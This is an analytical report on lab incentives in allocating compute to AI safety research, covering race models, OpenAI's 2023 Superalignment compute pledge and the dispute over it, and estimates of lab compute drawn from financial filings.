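Giving safety five times as much compute lowers the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent. The risk would fall further if the labs didn't respond by racing faster. Interpolating from Gan's results for more productive safety research implies that a 25 percent safety share would cut the risk to about 46 percent if capability research stayed at half of compute. The faster race therefore cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Gan uses this result to argue that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, won't slow the race.

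At a 25 percent safety share, though, the labs in the table have stopped serving customers altogether. They can do this because their payoff in the model doesn't include customer revenue. Real labs need that revenue to pay for chips, so they would probably speed up by less than Gan calculates. Leaving out revenue also means the model can't predict how much safety research a lab would choose. As Gan notes, a lab free to choose in the model would move its customers' compute into safety.

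### Restraint by one lab

A lab that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead. To test this, Gan has one of the three labs cut capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute while the other two respond as they like. The rivals reduce their share from 50 to 35 percent. Risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement that a common rule for all three labs would bring.

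An 18-point fall in the risk of catastrophe is a lot for one lab, but under Gan's formula for the contest, the lab's chance of winning the prize would drop from one third to about 1 percent. A lab that cut research only to 10 percent of compute would reduce the risk to 68 percent.

This argument applies less clearly to safety research, because publishing a safety method can make rivals' models safer too, while slowing down mainly reduces the danger from a lab's own models. In Gan's model, the racing labs do not learn from each other's safety research, so we can't infer from the 27 percent figure what one lab could achieve by funding more of it.

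Gan considers what would happen if every lab immediately published its capability findings. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added, so they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, so they still have a reason to race.

The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep it for the whole period, so they cannot make slowing down conditional on a rival doing the same. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-maximizing firms that can adjust their speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in alignment research, rises at a steady rate. The firms face no risk of disaster while the more capable one stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, the risk can grow the further it goes.

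Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. What the firms do depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarizes how dangerous it is to race:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace together.
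- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not.

When *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research advances at half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances at nine tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes voluntary restraint easier because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth.

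In the middle range, whether a firm slows down depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, a leader that briefly slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing. Both firms would be better off if both slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh agree with Gan that restraint by one lab can fail, but show that it can succeed if it leads the rival to slow down.

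Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm gains more from cheating if it can build a lead with internal models before its rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing may then survive only when the delay before deployment is short. Even when risk is high enough to favor pacing, a leader whose models are already far beyond the safety threshold may keep racing. In this model, the threshold rises without anyone paying for it, so the firms have a reason to wait for safety research but never have to decide whether to fund it.

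### Who gives up the compute

A lab that expands its safety research has to take compute from customers, capability research or both. A companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), compares the drawbacks of these options. It models a single lab whose regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose. The lab starts by using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. The assumed starting risk is again 75 percent.

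If customers give up all the extra compute, safety research rises to a constant 14.8 percent of compute, customers keep 35.2 percent and capability research stays at 50 percent. Risk falls to 57.7 percent without delaying any advance in capability. Gan assumes that the value of customer service grows with the square root of the compute used for it, so customers lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months.

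The lab can lower the risk further, to 51 percent, at the same cost if it starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and then gradually reduces that share. Safety knowledge gained early protects against almost all of the danger ahead. Customers also lose less early on, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

Moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research reduces hazard by about 25 percent more than moving it from customers, because it also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. But each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about 0.11 months, so customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need. If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after takeoff, it is better to take the extra safety compute from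 them now. If they could use less, some should come from capability research as well. In a version of the model where customers can never use more than 45 percent, the best constant split is 40.7 percent for capability research, 14.3 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, and risk falls to 54.8 percent.

The answer depends heavily on how much compute capability research starts with. If its share is above 64 percent, the loss from slowing it is small enough that it should give up some compute in either case, and Gan interprets Anthropic's 2026 accounts as suggesting a share that high. The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers, which Gan assumes rather than measures. Gan's results concern what a regulator should require. The lab in the model has no goals of its own, so the results don't predict which users of compute a real lab would protect.

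### What spillover changes

Some safety research also makes models more capable, an effect known as spillover. Gan tests how much spillover matters by having the regulator fix the lab's compute shares before learning which of 13 possible accounts of safety research is true. The accounts differ in how productive the research is, whether its findings still apply to stronger models and whether it has spillover, among other things.

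In the ten cases without spillover, a regulator who chooses in advance gets risk within 0.15 percentage points of what full knowledge would have achieved at the same limit on lost services. With spillover, the difference can reach 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that capability research eventually frees. Safety research that also advances capability causes less delay and smaller losses for customers, so a regulator who had known about the spillover would have required more of it.

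Knowing for certain whether safety research spills over into capability would eliminate that 5.9-point loss, but learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. The blurred line between safety and capability research is therefore a practical problem, because regulators who misjudge how safety research affects capability could set the required safety share too low.

In a race, spillover could have a further effect that Gan's models do not include. Even a lab that cared little about catastrophe would have a commercial reason to fund safety research that improves its product. It could then report a large safety share while neglecting safety problems with no commercial payoff, and the research it funded would speed up the development of more dangerous models. This is an inference from the incentives in the racing model.

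### When profit favors safety

Unsafe products can also cost a company money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. The agency can reduce such errors by collecting more data and training the model further.

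A firm that spends more on safety lowers its own accident costs and also takes business from its rivals. The industry gains only from the lower costs, so competing firms tend to spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit. Suppose there are five firms and their products score 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Tsoy's formulas imply that a small reduction in one firm's accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry. Competition can still reduce total safety spending, because it leaves each firm with less profit to protect.

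The model's supplier may spend too little on safety training because the training benefits every customer, but the supplier recovers only part of that value when it negotiates fees. Frontier labs are mostly in this position. Tsoy analyzes everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risk. A lab could therefore have a strong commercial reason to stop its chatbot from giving bad advice and a much weaker one to study how people might lose control of AI.

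In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) let labs buy compute and choose how to divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a lab's chance of winning but can also make its system harder to keep safe:

performance = *B* × (performance compute)^*β*

safety = *A* × (safety compute)^*α* × performance^(−*θ*)

Here *α* measures how well safety responds to compute, and *β* measures how well performance does. (They are unrelated to the *α* and *β* in Fudenberg and Koh's model.) The number *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. When the labs are identical, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α* ÷ *β*.

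For example, suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a lab doubles its compute for both safety and performance. If *θ* is 2, its safety level falls by 29 percent, because the more capable system creates problems faster than the extra safety research solves them. If *θ* is 0.5, its safety level rises by 19 percent. Cheaper compute can therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, even if labs keep the same safety share. A negative *θ* describes a market in which safety and performance improve together. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe.

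They also find that a large enough subsidy to one lab can make disaster very unlikely, because the lab gets so far ahead that it can stop worrying about competitors and spend its cheap compute on safety. Smaller subsidies can make disaster more likely. They tested these claims numerically over many sets of parameter values but did not prove them. The result about large subsidies also assumes that a lab cares about performance only as a way to win.

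If cheaper capital works like a subsidy, the money OpenAI raised under its profit cap could have made safety research easier to afford, but only if it gave the company an overwhelming lead. A moderate advantage over well-funded rivals could have intensified the race instead. Jensen and colleagues do not model profit caps, so this is an inference from their work.

### Whether a profit cap acts like a smaller prize

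If labs race because the prize is large, a profit cap that takes away part of it might slow them down. The closest formal test of this idea models the Windfall Clause. Bova and colleagues add the clause to the 2016 race model by having the winner donate a fraction of the prize to good causes. Losing is then less bad for the other labs because they also value what the donations achieve.

In the earlier example, the leader was 0.2 ahead, enmity was 0.5 and the leader chose a safety level of 0.4. If every lab pledges half the prize and values a donated dollar 80% as much as one it keeps, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and the leader raises its safety level to 0.72. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, even though it gives away half its winnings, because it is much more likely to survive.

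The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and it works only if the labs value the donations. If they considered the donated money worthless, the clause would shrink the benefits to winners and losers in the same proportion, and the leader would choose the same level of safety as before.

In the main scenario of Gan's racing model, each lab ends up with some value, *B*, if no catastrophe occurs, and the winner gets a further 3*B*. A cap that limited every lab's total to 2*B* would reduce the winner's extra prize from 3*B* to *B*. Gan reports that with a prize of that size, capability research falls from 50 to 8.4 percent of compute, and risk falls from 75 to 48.7 percent. Gan does not discuss profit caps, so treating one as a smaller prize is an inference.

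That inference holds only if investors expect returns high enough for the cap to matter and the lab's decision makers care less about money that goes to the nonprofit. Directors who want to fund the nonprofit's mission might value that money as much as investors value their returns, and would then have the same reason to race.

The cap would also have to apply to every lab, and OpenAI was the only major lab that had one. A single capped lab would resemble the lab that slows down alone in Gan's model. Even if the cap made that lab stop almost all capability research, risk would fall only to about 57 percent under Gan's assumptions, and a partial slowdown would reduce it less.

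Labs can slow capability research without spending more compute on safety. When the prize is smaller, labs in Gan's model slow down, but they use the freed compute to serve customers, and safety research stays at 5 percent of compute. Risk still falls in the model because safety researchers have more time.

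## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much more capable than people. Within a year, it had dissolved the team leading that research, and people familiar with the team said the team had never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI replied that it was keeping its promise. OpenAI had a profit cap and a nonprofit in control at the time, so the dispute is evidence about what that structure achieved.

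### What OpenAI promised

*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new OpenAI team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It later repeated the pledge, adding that it would use the compute "over the next four years" to solve "the problem of superintelligence alignment".

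OpenAI used "superintelligence" to mean AI systems much smarter than humans, which it thought could arrive within the decade. Its main method for making models behave, reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on people judging a model's answers. OpenAI expected the method to fail once models produced work that people could not reliably judge. It aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

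The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. To get there, it would develop ways for AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and study how models apply what they learn from human supervision to tasks that nobody can check. It would automate the search for bad behavior and for suspicious activity inside a model. It would also train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them.

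This plan called for the most compute at the end, once an automated researcher existed, so a slow start would not have been a clear sign of bad faith. But the team still needed substantial compute from the beginning, because the earlier steps required training many models.

OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected "many teams to contribute". It also said the team's work would add to the company's existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, disinformation, bias and other harms. Both statements mattered later, when OpenAI explained what the pledge covered.

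People soon shortened the promise. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Without the words "secured to date", the pledge sounds like a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI has at any time, which would be a much larger commitment for a fast-growing company.

### What the team received

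Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike's post, which said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". Leike also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". This is the strongest testimony on the record because Leike gave it under his own name and knew what the team had asked for, but he gave no figure for the compute it received.

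Four days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited a half-dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

Researchers who needed more chips between budget meetings could request "flex" compute. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals to the team, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

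A lab that is short of chips has to refuse many teams, so a refusal alone means little. These refusals are more telling because the team was far below the promised amount when it asked. They also weaken one innocent explanation, that about 25 people couldn't find a use for so many chips. The team may not have been able to use the full 20 percent, but it had projects that needed more than it got.

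The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, which left the team without the only member influential enough to argue successfully for chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, even while Sutskever was there. Neither account suggests that the team could use the public pledge to make OpenAI provide the chips.

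The team did publish some research. In December 2023 it described experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders resigned, while other safety researchers were also leaving. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the remaining members into its broader research arm rather than keep them isolated. Researchers in a larger group might get better access to chips because they can share its budget. But the change also eliminated the only budget that anyone could easily have compared with the pledge.

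Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn interpreted this as a shift toward testing models already in development and away from theoretical work on making more powerful future models safe. Testing current models is also safety research, but it was not the work OpenAI had assigned to the Superalignment team.

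A 2026 New Yorker investigation, based partly on internal documents, gave a percentage for the team's compute. Tech Brew's summary puts it at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, but does not specify what total this is a percentage of or who supplied the figure. The New Yorker's sources may include some of the people who spoke to Kahn, so the two reports are not necessarily independent.

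The age of the hardware matters because 20 percent of a company's chips may not provide 20 percent of its computing power. Suppose half of a company's chips are new and half are old ones that run a third as fast. If the company gives safety researchers 20 percent of its chips, all of them old, the researchers get 10 percent of its computing power.

### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In July 2024, five senators sent Altman a letter with twelve questions about safety and employment practices (U.S. Senate, 2024). It opened with the pledge, which the senators described as a commitment of 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources to research on AI safety". They asked whether OpenAI planned to honor the pledge and what steps it was taking to do so. They also asked what percentage it was giving to safety research if it did not plan to honor the pledge.

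OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period. It wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team's. OpenAI said it was still upholding the commitment but did not report how much of that compute it had used so far.

In an August 1, 2024 post reproduced by NDTV, Altman described the commitment as at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" for safety efforts "across the entire company". He did not mention that the pledge covered only compute already secured, although the company's reply to the senators had included that limit. A reader of the post could easily have concluded that a fifth of OpenAI's current compute was going to safety.

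People have understood the promise to cover three different sets of work:

- **The Superalignment team's research.** The opening paragraph of the announcement supports this, since it introduces the team and the compute in the same sentence.
- **Research on aligning superintelligence by any team.** This fits the fuller version of the pledge, which names the problem and is followed by the remark about many teams.
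- **All safety work at OpenAI.** This is the company's 2024 interpretation.

The second interpretation fits the announcement best. OpenAI was right that it had not reserved all the compute for one team, but the announcement does not support counting every kind of safety work toward the pledge. OpenAI had distinguished the new effort from its existing work on ChatGPT and misuse. If that existing work counted, OpenAI could have met part of its pledge without starting anything new.

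Under the broad interpretation, OpenAI's reply and Kahn's report could also both be true. The Superalignment team could have received 1 or 2 percent of the compute while other teams used enough on other safety work to put the company on course for 20 percent. Kahn's sources knew their own team's budget but may not have known what every other team used. OpenAI could have settled this by publishing the total and listing the projects it counted.

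The more broadly a company defines what counts toward such a pledge, the more easily it can reach 20 percent with work unrelated to the original purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI gave another figure of about 20 percent, but that was the extra compute that its safety monitoring required (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). It is not evidence that OpenAI kept its 2023 pledge, which was for research.

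### What the Musk trial added

Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave some background on safety research but did not establish how much compute the Superalignment team received. The lawsuit might have produced better evidence, since lawyers could question witnesses under oath about internal decisions.

Piedmont Exedra reported the testimony of Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) Campbell said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products during her time there, and that its mission would be difficult to achieve without the work of the safety teams it closed. Under cross-examination, she agreed that developing commercial AI products took computing power, but said that computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

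Campbell's account supports the view that OpenAI's priorities had changed, but it doesn't show how the company divided its chips. The report also places the closure of the Superalignment team at the end of 2024, when OpenAI closed the Readiness team. News coverage from May 2024 is better evidence for the date because journalists reported the closure as it happened.

Former board member Natasha McCauley testified that the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it. If so, the nonprofit directors would have struggled to check a compute pledge even though they controlled the company. But McCauley left the board in November 2023, and her reported testimony did not concern the pledge.

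The judge warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Both sides therefore had less to gain from proving how OpenAI used its chips. Musk lost because he filed too late, so the verdict is not a finding about the pledge. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he planned to appeal.

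### How much compute the pledge covered

OpenAI never published how many chips its 20 percent represented. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the 2023 figure approximates the compute OpenAI had secured when it made the pledge, a fifth would be about 20,600 H100-equivalents. That is a large amount for research. Epoch AI notes that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so 20,600 might support roughly one.

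But the number stays the same while the company grows. That 20,600 would have been about 5 percent of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2024 and only 1.2 percent by the end of 2025. OpenAI could have kept the promise in full while the pledge's share of its compute fell by more than 90 percent.

The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and then most of the commitment in the fourth. The table applies these schedules to the stand-in figure of 103,000. The last row shows the stronger promise many people thought OpenAI had made.

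| H100-equivalents for the pledged research | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20,600 (20% of all compute) | 20,600 (5.3%) | 20,600 (1.2%) |
| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5,150 (5%) | 5,150 (1.3%) | 5,150 (0.3%) |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1,030 (1%) | 1,030 (0.3%) | 1,030 (0.06%) |
| 20% of current compute | 20,600 (20%) | 77,200 (20%) | 340,000 (20%) |

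The first two schedules could both count as "20 percent over four years", but they differ by a factor of four in total compute. Setting aside 20,600 chips, a fifth of the total, for all four years provides 82,400 chip-years, where a chip-year is one H100-equivalent running for a year. Using 5,150 chips each year provides 20,600 chip-years, which is what a fifth of the chips would produce in one year.

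Either amount is small compared with OpenAI's later computing capacity. Its entire fleet at the end of 2025 could deliver 82,400 chip-years in about 18 days, and 20,600 in less than five days.

A company whose compute is growing can also keep such a promise while disrupting its other work less if it waits. If OpenAI left 17 of the 20 percentage points to the fourth year, it would need about 17,500 H100-equivalents from July 2026 to July 2027. That is around 1 percent of what it had at the end of 2025, and it has added more since. In 2023, the same chips would have been a sixth of its compute. But when a company waits, researchers lose the early experiments that might have guided the later ones.

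These figures are only illustrative, partly because OpenAI made the pledge about six months before Epoch AI's first estimate. If OpenAI's compute was already quadrupling every year, it had about half the estimated amount in July 2023, or 51,500 H100-equivalents. A fifth of that would be 10,300.

The figure could also be larger, depending on what "secured" means. OpenAI rents most of its hardware from cloud companies, so the compute it had secured could include capacity it had reserved but not yet received. The phrase "over the next four years" might even describe when that capacity would arrive. If OpenAI had already reserved everything it was using at the end of 2024 when it made the pledge, a fifth would be 77,200. The plausible amounts therefore run from about 10,000 to more than 70,000, without accounting for different schedules for using the compute.

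If the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent is right, the team received less than its share under either of the two even schedules. This assumes the figure refers to all of OpenAI's compute while the team existed, from July 2023 to May 2024. Steady growth between Epoch AI's estimates, and the same assumption about early 2023, imply an average of about 100,000 H100-equivalents over those months, so the team would have had between 1,000 and 2,000. The weaker schedule, 5 percent a year, required about 2,600 with the smaller July 2023 total, and more with the larger ones. OpenAI could still be keeping its promise if it counts other teams' work or leaves most of the compute until later.

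The pledge was also for a share of all OpenAI's compute, including the chips that served customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between customers and R&D in 2025, so 20 percent of that year's total would have been about 40 percent of R&D compute. Giving that much to safety research would have required a major change in how the company did research, whereas 20,600 H100-equivalents would have been about 2.4 percent of its R&D compute by the end of the year.

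### What one case can show

The evidence that the Superalignment team was short of compute is fairly strong. Leike said so publicly, and several other people anonymously described the same refused requests in detail. They had reason to withhold their names, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested equity of former employees who criticized the company. Altman said OpenAI had never done this and would change the paperwork. But the threat may have discouraged others from speaking, so the lack of more named witnesses is weak evidence against their account.

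The sources may also have had grievances, since people who lose a budget dispute are more likely to contact a journalist than people who win one. The half-dozen sources were close to one small team and may have learned about its budget from the same few colleagues, so their agreement is less persuasive than six separate inspections of OpenAI's records would be. Their accounts are good evidence that the team got far less than its members expected, but weaker evidence for an exact percentage.

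Whether OpenAI broke its promise is less clear, because it depends on what the promise covered. If OpenAI promised the Superalignment team a fifth of its 2023 compute throughout the team's existence, it almost certainly broke the promise. If the promise covered superintelligence alignment research by any team before July 2027, OpenAI still has time to keep it, but would have to show that its other teams are doing that research. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster), an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." A press representative's reply doesn't show how much compute OpenAI uses for this research, but it makes a large, continuing program seem less likely.

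The profit cap and the nonprofit's control did not prevent the shortage. Executives set the compute budgets each quarter. Nobody can tell from this case whether the cap affected those budgets, because there is no way to observe how an uncapped OpenAI would have treated the same team. One case also can't establish how often labs fail to keep such promises. That would require pledges from several labs with terms clear enough to compare.

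### Terms for a checkable pledge

Leike and Sutskever wrote the announcement and led the team, but according to Kahn's source, nobody gave the team a clear method for calculating the 20 percent. Most of the missing terms would have fit on one page.

| Term | OpenAI's wording in 2023 | What a checkable pledge would state |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Compute "secured to date", with no amount | A fixed number of chip-hours, or a share of all compute or R&D compute in each period |
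| Unit | None | H100-equivalent hours, so that slow chips count for less |
| Schedule | "Over the next four years" | A minimum for every quarter |
| Eligible work | Superintelligence alignment | A definition with examples, and rules for safety monitoring and for research that also improves capabilities |
| Control | A new team, with many teams contributing | Who can claim the chips, and who takes over if a team closes |
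| Unused compute | Nothing | Whether it carries over to later quarters |
| Reporting | A plan to share research results | Regular figures for compute, checked by someone with access to the records |
| Changes | Nothing | Who can alter the pledge, how much notice they must give and what happens if the lab misses a minimum |

A lab could pledge a fixed amount of compute or a percentage of its total. A fixed amount is easier to plan for, and researchers can rely on it even if the company's total shrinks. A percentage keeps safety research growing with the company, but it might give researchers more compute than they can use well. A lab could combine the two by promising a fixed minimum and a percentage that it reviews every year.

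Counting only the compute that researchers use could also mislead. A team might run wasteful experiments to reach its quota, or use little because managers refuse its requests. A lab could instead report how much compute it made available, how much the researchers used, and how much they requested but didn't get. The last figure would have been especially useful in OpenAI's case, because the sources mainly complained that the team's requests for more compute were refused.

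A quarterly minimum would also have exposed the dispute much sooner. OpenAI would have had to report its first result in the autumn of 2023, while Sutskever and Leike were still at the company to contest it.

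## What financial accounts and outside estimates show

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so evidence of their computing power appears in electricity figures, suppliers' filings and press reports of their bills, as well as in their own accounts. Analysts use this evidence to estimate how much computing power a lab has and roughly how much of it serves customers.

### From power and money to chips

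OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it used had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from these figures. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had recently been selling, and divides the added power by what each type draws. Including servers and supporting equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and the newer GB200 about 2,090, but the GB200 is rated 2.5 times as fast. A hundred megawatts can therefore run about 69,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match 121,000 H100s, so OpenAI's computing power could quadruple each year while its power capacity only tripled.

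Small ambiguities in the disclosure can shift the result a lot. OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, and it is unclear whether its figure covers only computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 10 percent chance that it covers the whole building, in which case the power available to chips was lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

The other method starts from money. Analysts estimate how fast a lab was spending at a given date, then divide by the price of running one chip for a year. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch AI's central figures are $3.58 billion a year and $1.95 per chip-hour:

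$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

The two methods give similar estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents from power and 1.64 million from spending. Their estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 384,000 and 506,000 respectively. Because the methods use different inputs, their closer agreement for 2025 is good evidence that the total for that year is roughly right.

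Anthropic's total is less certain. The main evidence for its power capacity is a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, in which OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of its own capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, or because it pays less for chips designed by Amazon and Google. One Amazon campus in Indiana, which Anthropic probably has largely to itself, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

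Computing power is even harder to estimate for labs inside larger companies. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

Announced deals are a weaker guide to what a lab uses. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* reported that the news outlet The Information had counted $517 billion in deals announced by Anthropic in the 11 months to September 2026. The article warned that Anthropic might have unannounced deals and might not use everything it had signed for. Two months later, the company's amended filing gave a total of $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Deals signed after the count may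 explain part of the gap.

Some commitments are also binding for only a small part of their headline value. Willison (2026) quotes the registration statement of SpaceX, which rents data centers to Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in all, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

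### Splitting the bill between research and customers

Press reports put OpenAI's cloud spending in 2024 at $6.8 billion. About $5 billion of its compute spending that year went to R&D, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Denain and Wu put the final training runs of released models at only about $500 million of that. They compared this with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. For those companies, they worked out the cost of each final run from the number of calculations it took:

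cost = calculations ÷ (peak calculations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. A run of 10²⁴ calculations on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed, costs about $2.2 million at 25 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour. Within the ranges that Denain and Wu consider likely for pretraining, the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. In their central estimates, final runs account for 12 percent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI.

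That leaves about $4.5 billion of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 for everything else. Most of the company's safety research would be included in that amount, though the safety training of a released model would count toward the model's final training run. The estimate doesn't divide the money any further.

For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI relied on press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and had a gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product, so a 40 percent margin implies direct costs of $2.7 billion. Epoch AI treats all of that as inference, which puts about 60 percent of the combined spending toward R&D and 40 percent toward serving customers. The true figure for inference would be lower if direct costs included anything other than chips, such as customer support. The revenue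 figure was also a projection from December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing figures are also hard to compare because the two labs account differently for models that customers use through cloud companies. Anthropic counts all the revenue from these products as its own and pays for the chips. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 percent of the revenue and didn't pay for the chips, so its compute total probably leaves them out. Epoch AI's high estimate is that the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models equaled 25 percent of OpenAI's own fleet. At that estimate, counting them would change OpenAI's 2025 split from even to 40 percent for R&D and 60 percent for customers, although its researchers received the same amount of computing power.

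### What Anthropic's filing adds

In October 2026, Anthropic's registration statement provided company figures for some of what had previously been estimated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.286 billion. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) relayed a press report that Anthropic would spend around $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, which together come within 1 percent of the filed total.

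Gan calculates from the filing that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 40 percent for 2025 is slightly above Gan's limit. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) also estimates that less than a third of the spending in the first half of 2026 served customers. This supports Gan's reading of the filing, although both estimates depend on the same accounts. Rijo notes that the amended filing's interim statements, which cover the first nine months of 2026, are unaudited.

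The ceiling on paying customers gives a floor for everything else, by subtraction:

1. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the half-year.
2. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of it, or $2.4 billion.
3. Everything else therefore accounted for at least 73 percent, or $6.5 billion.

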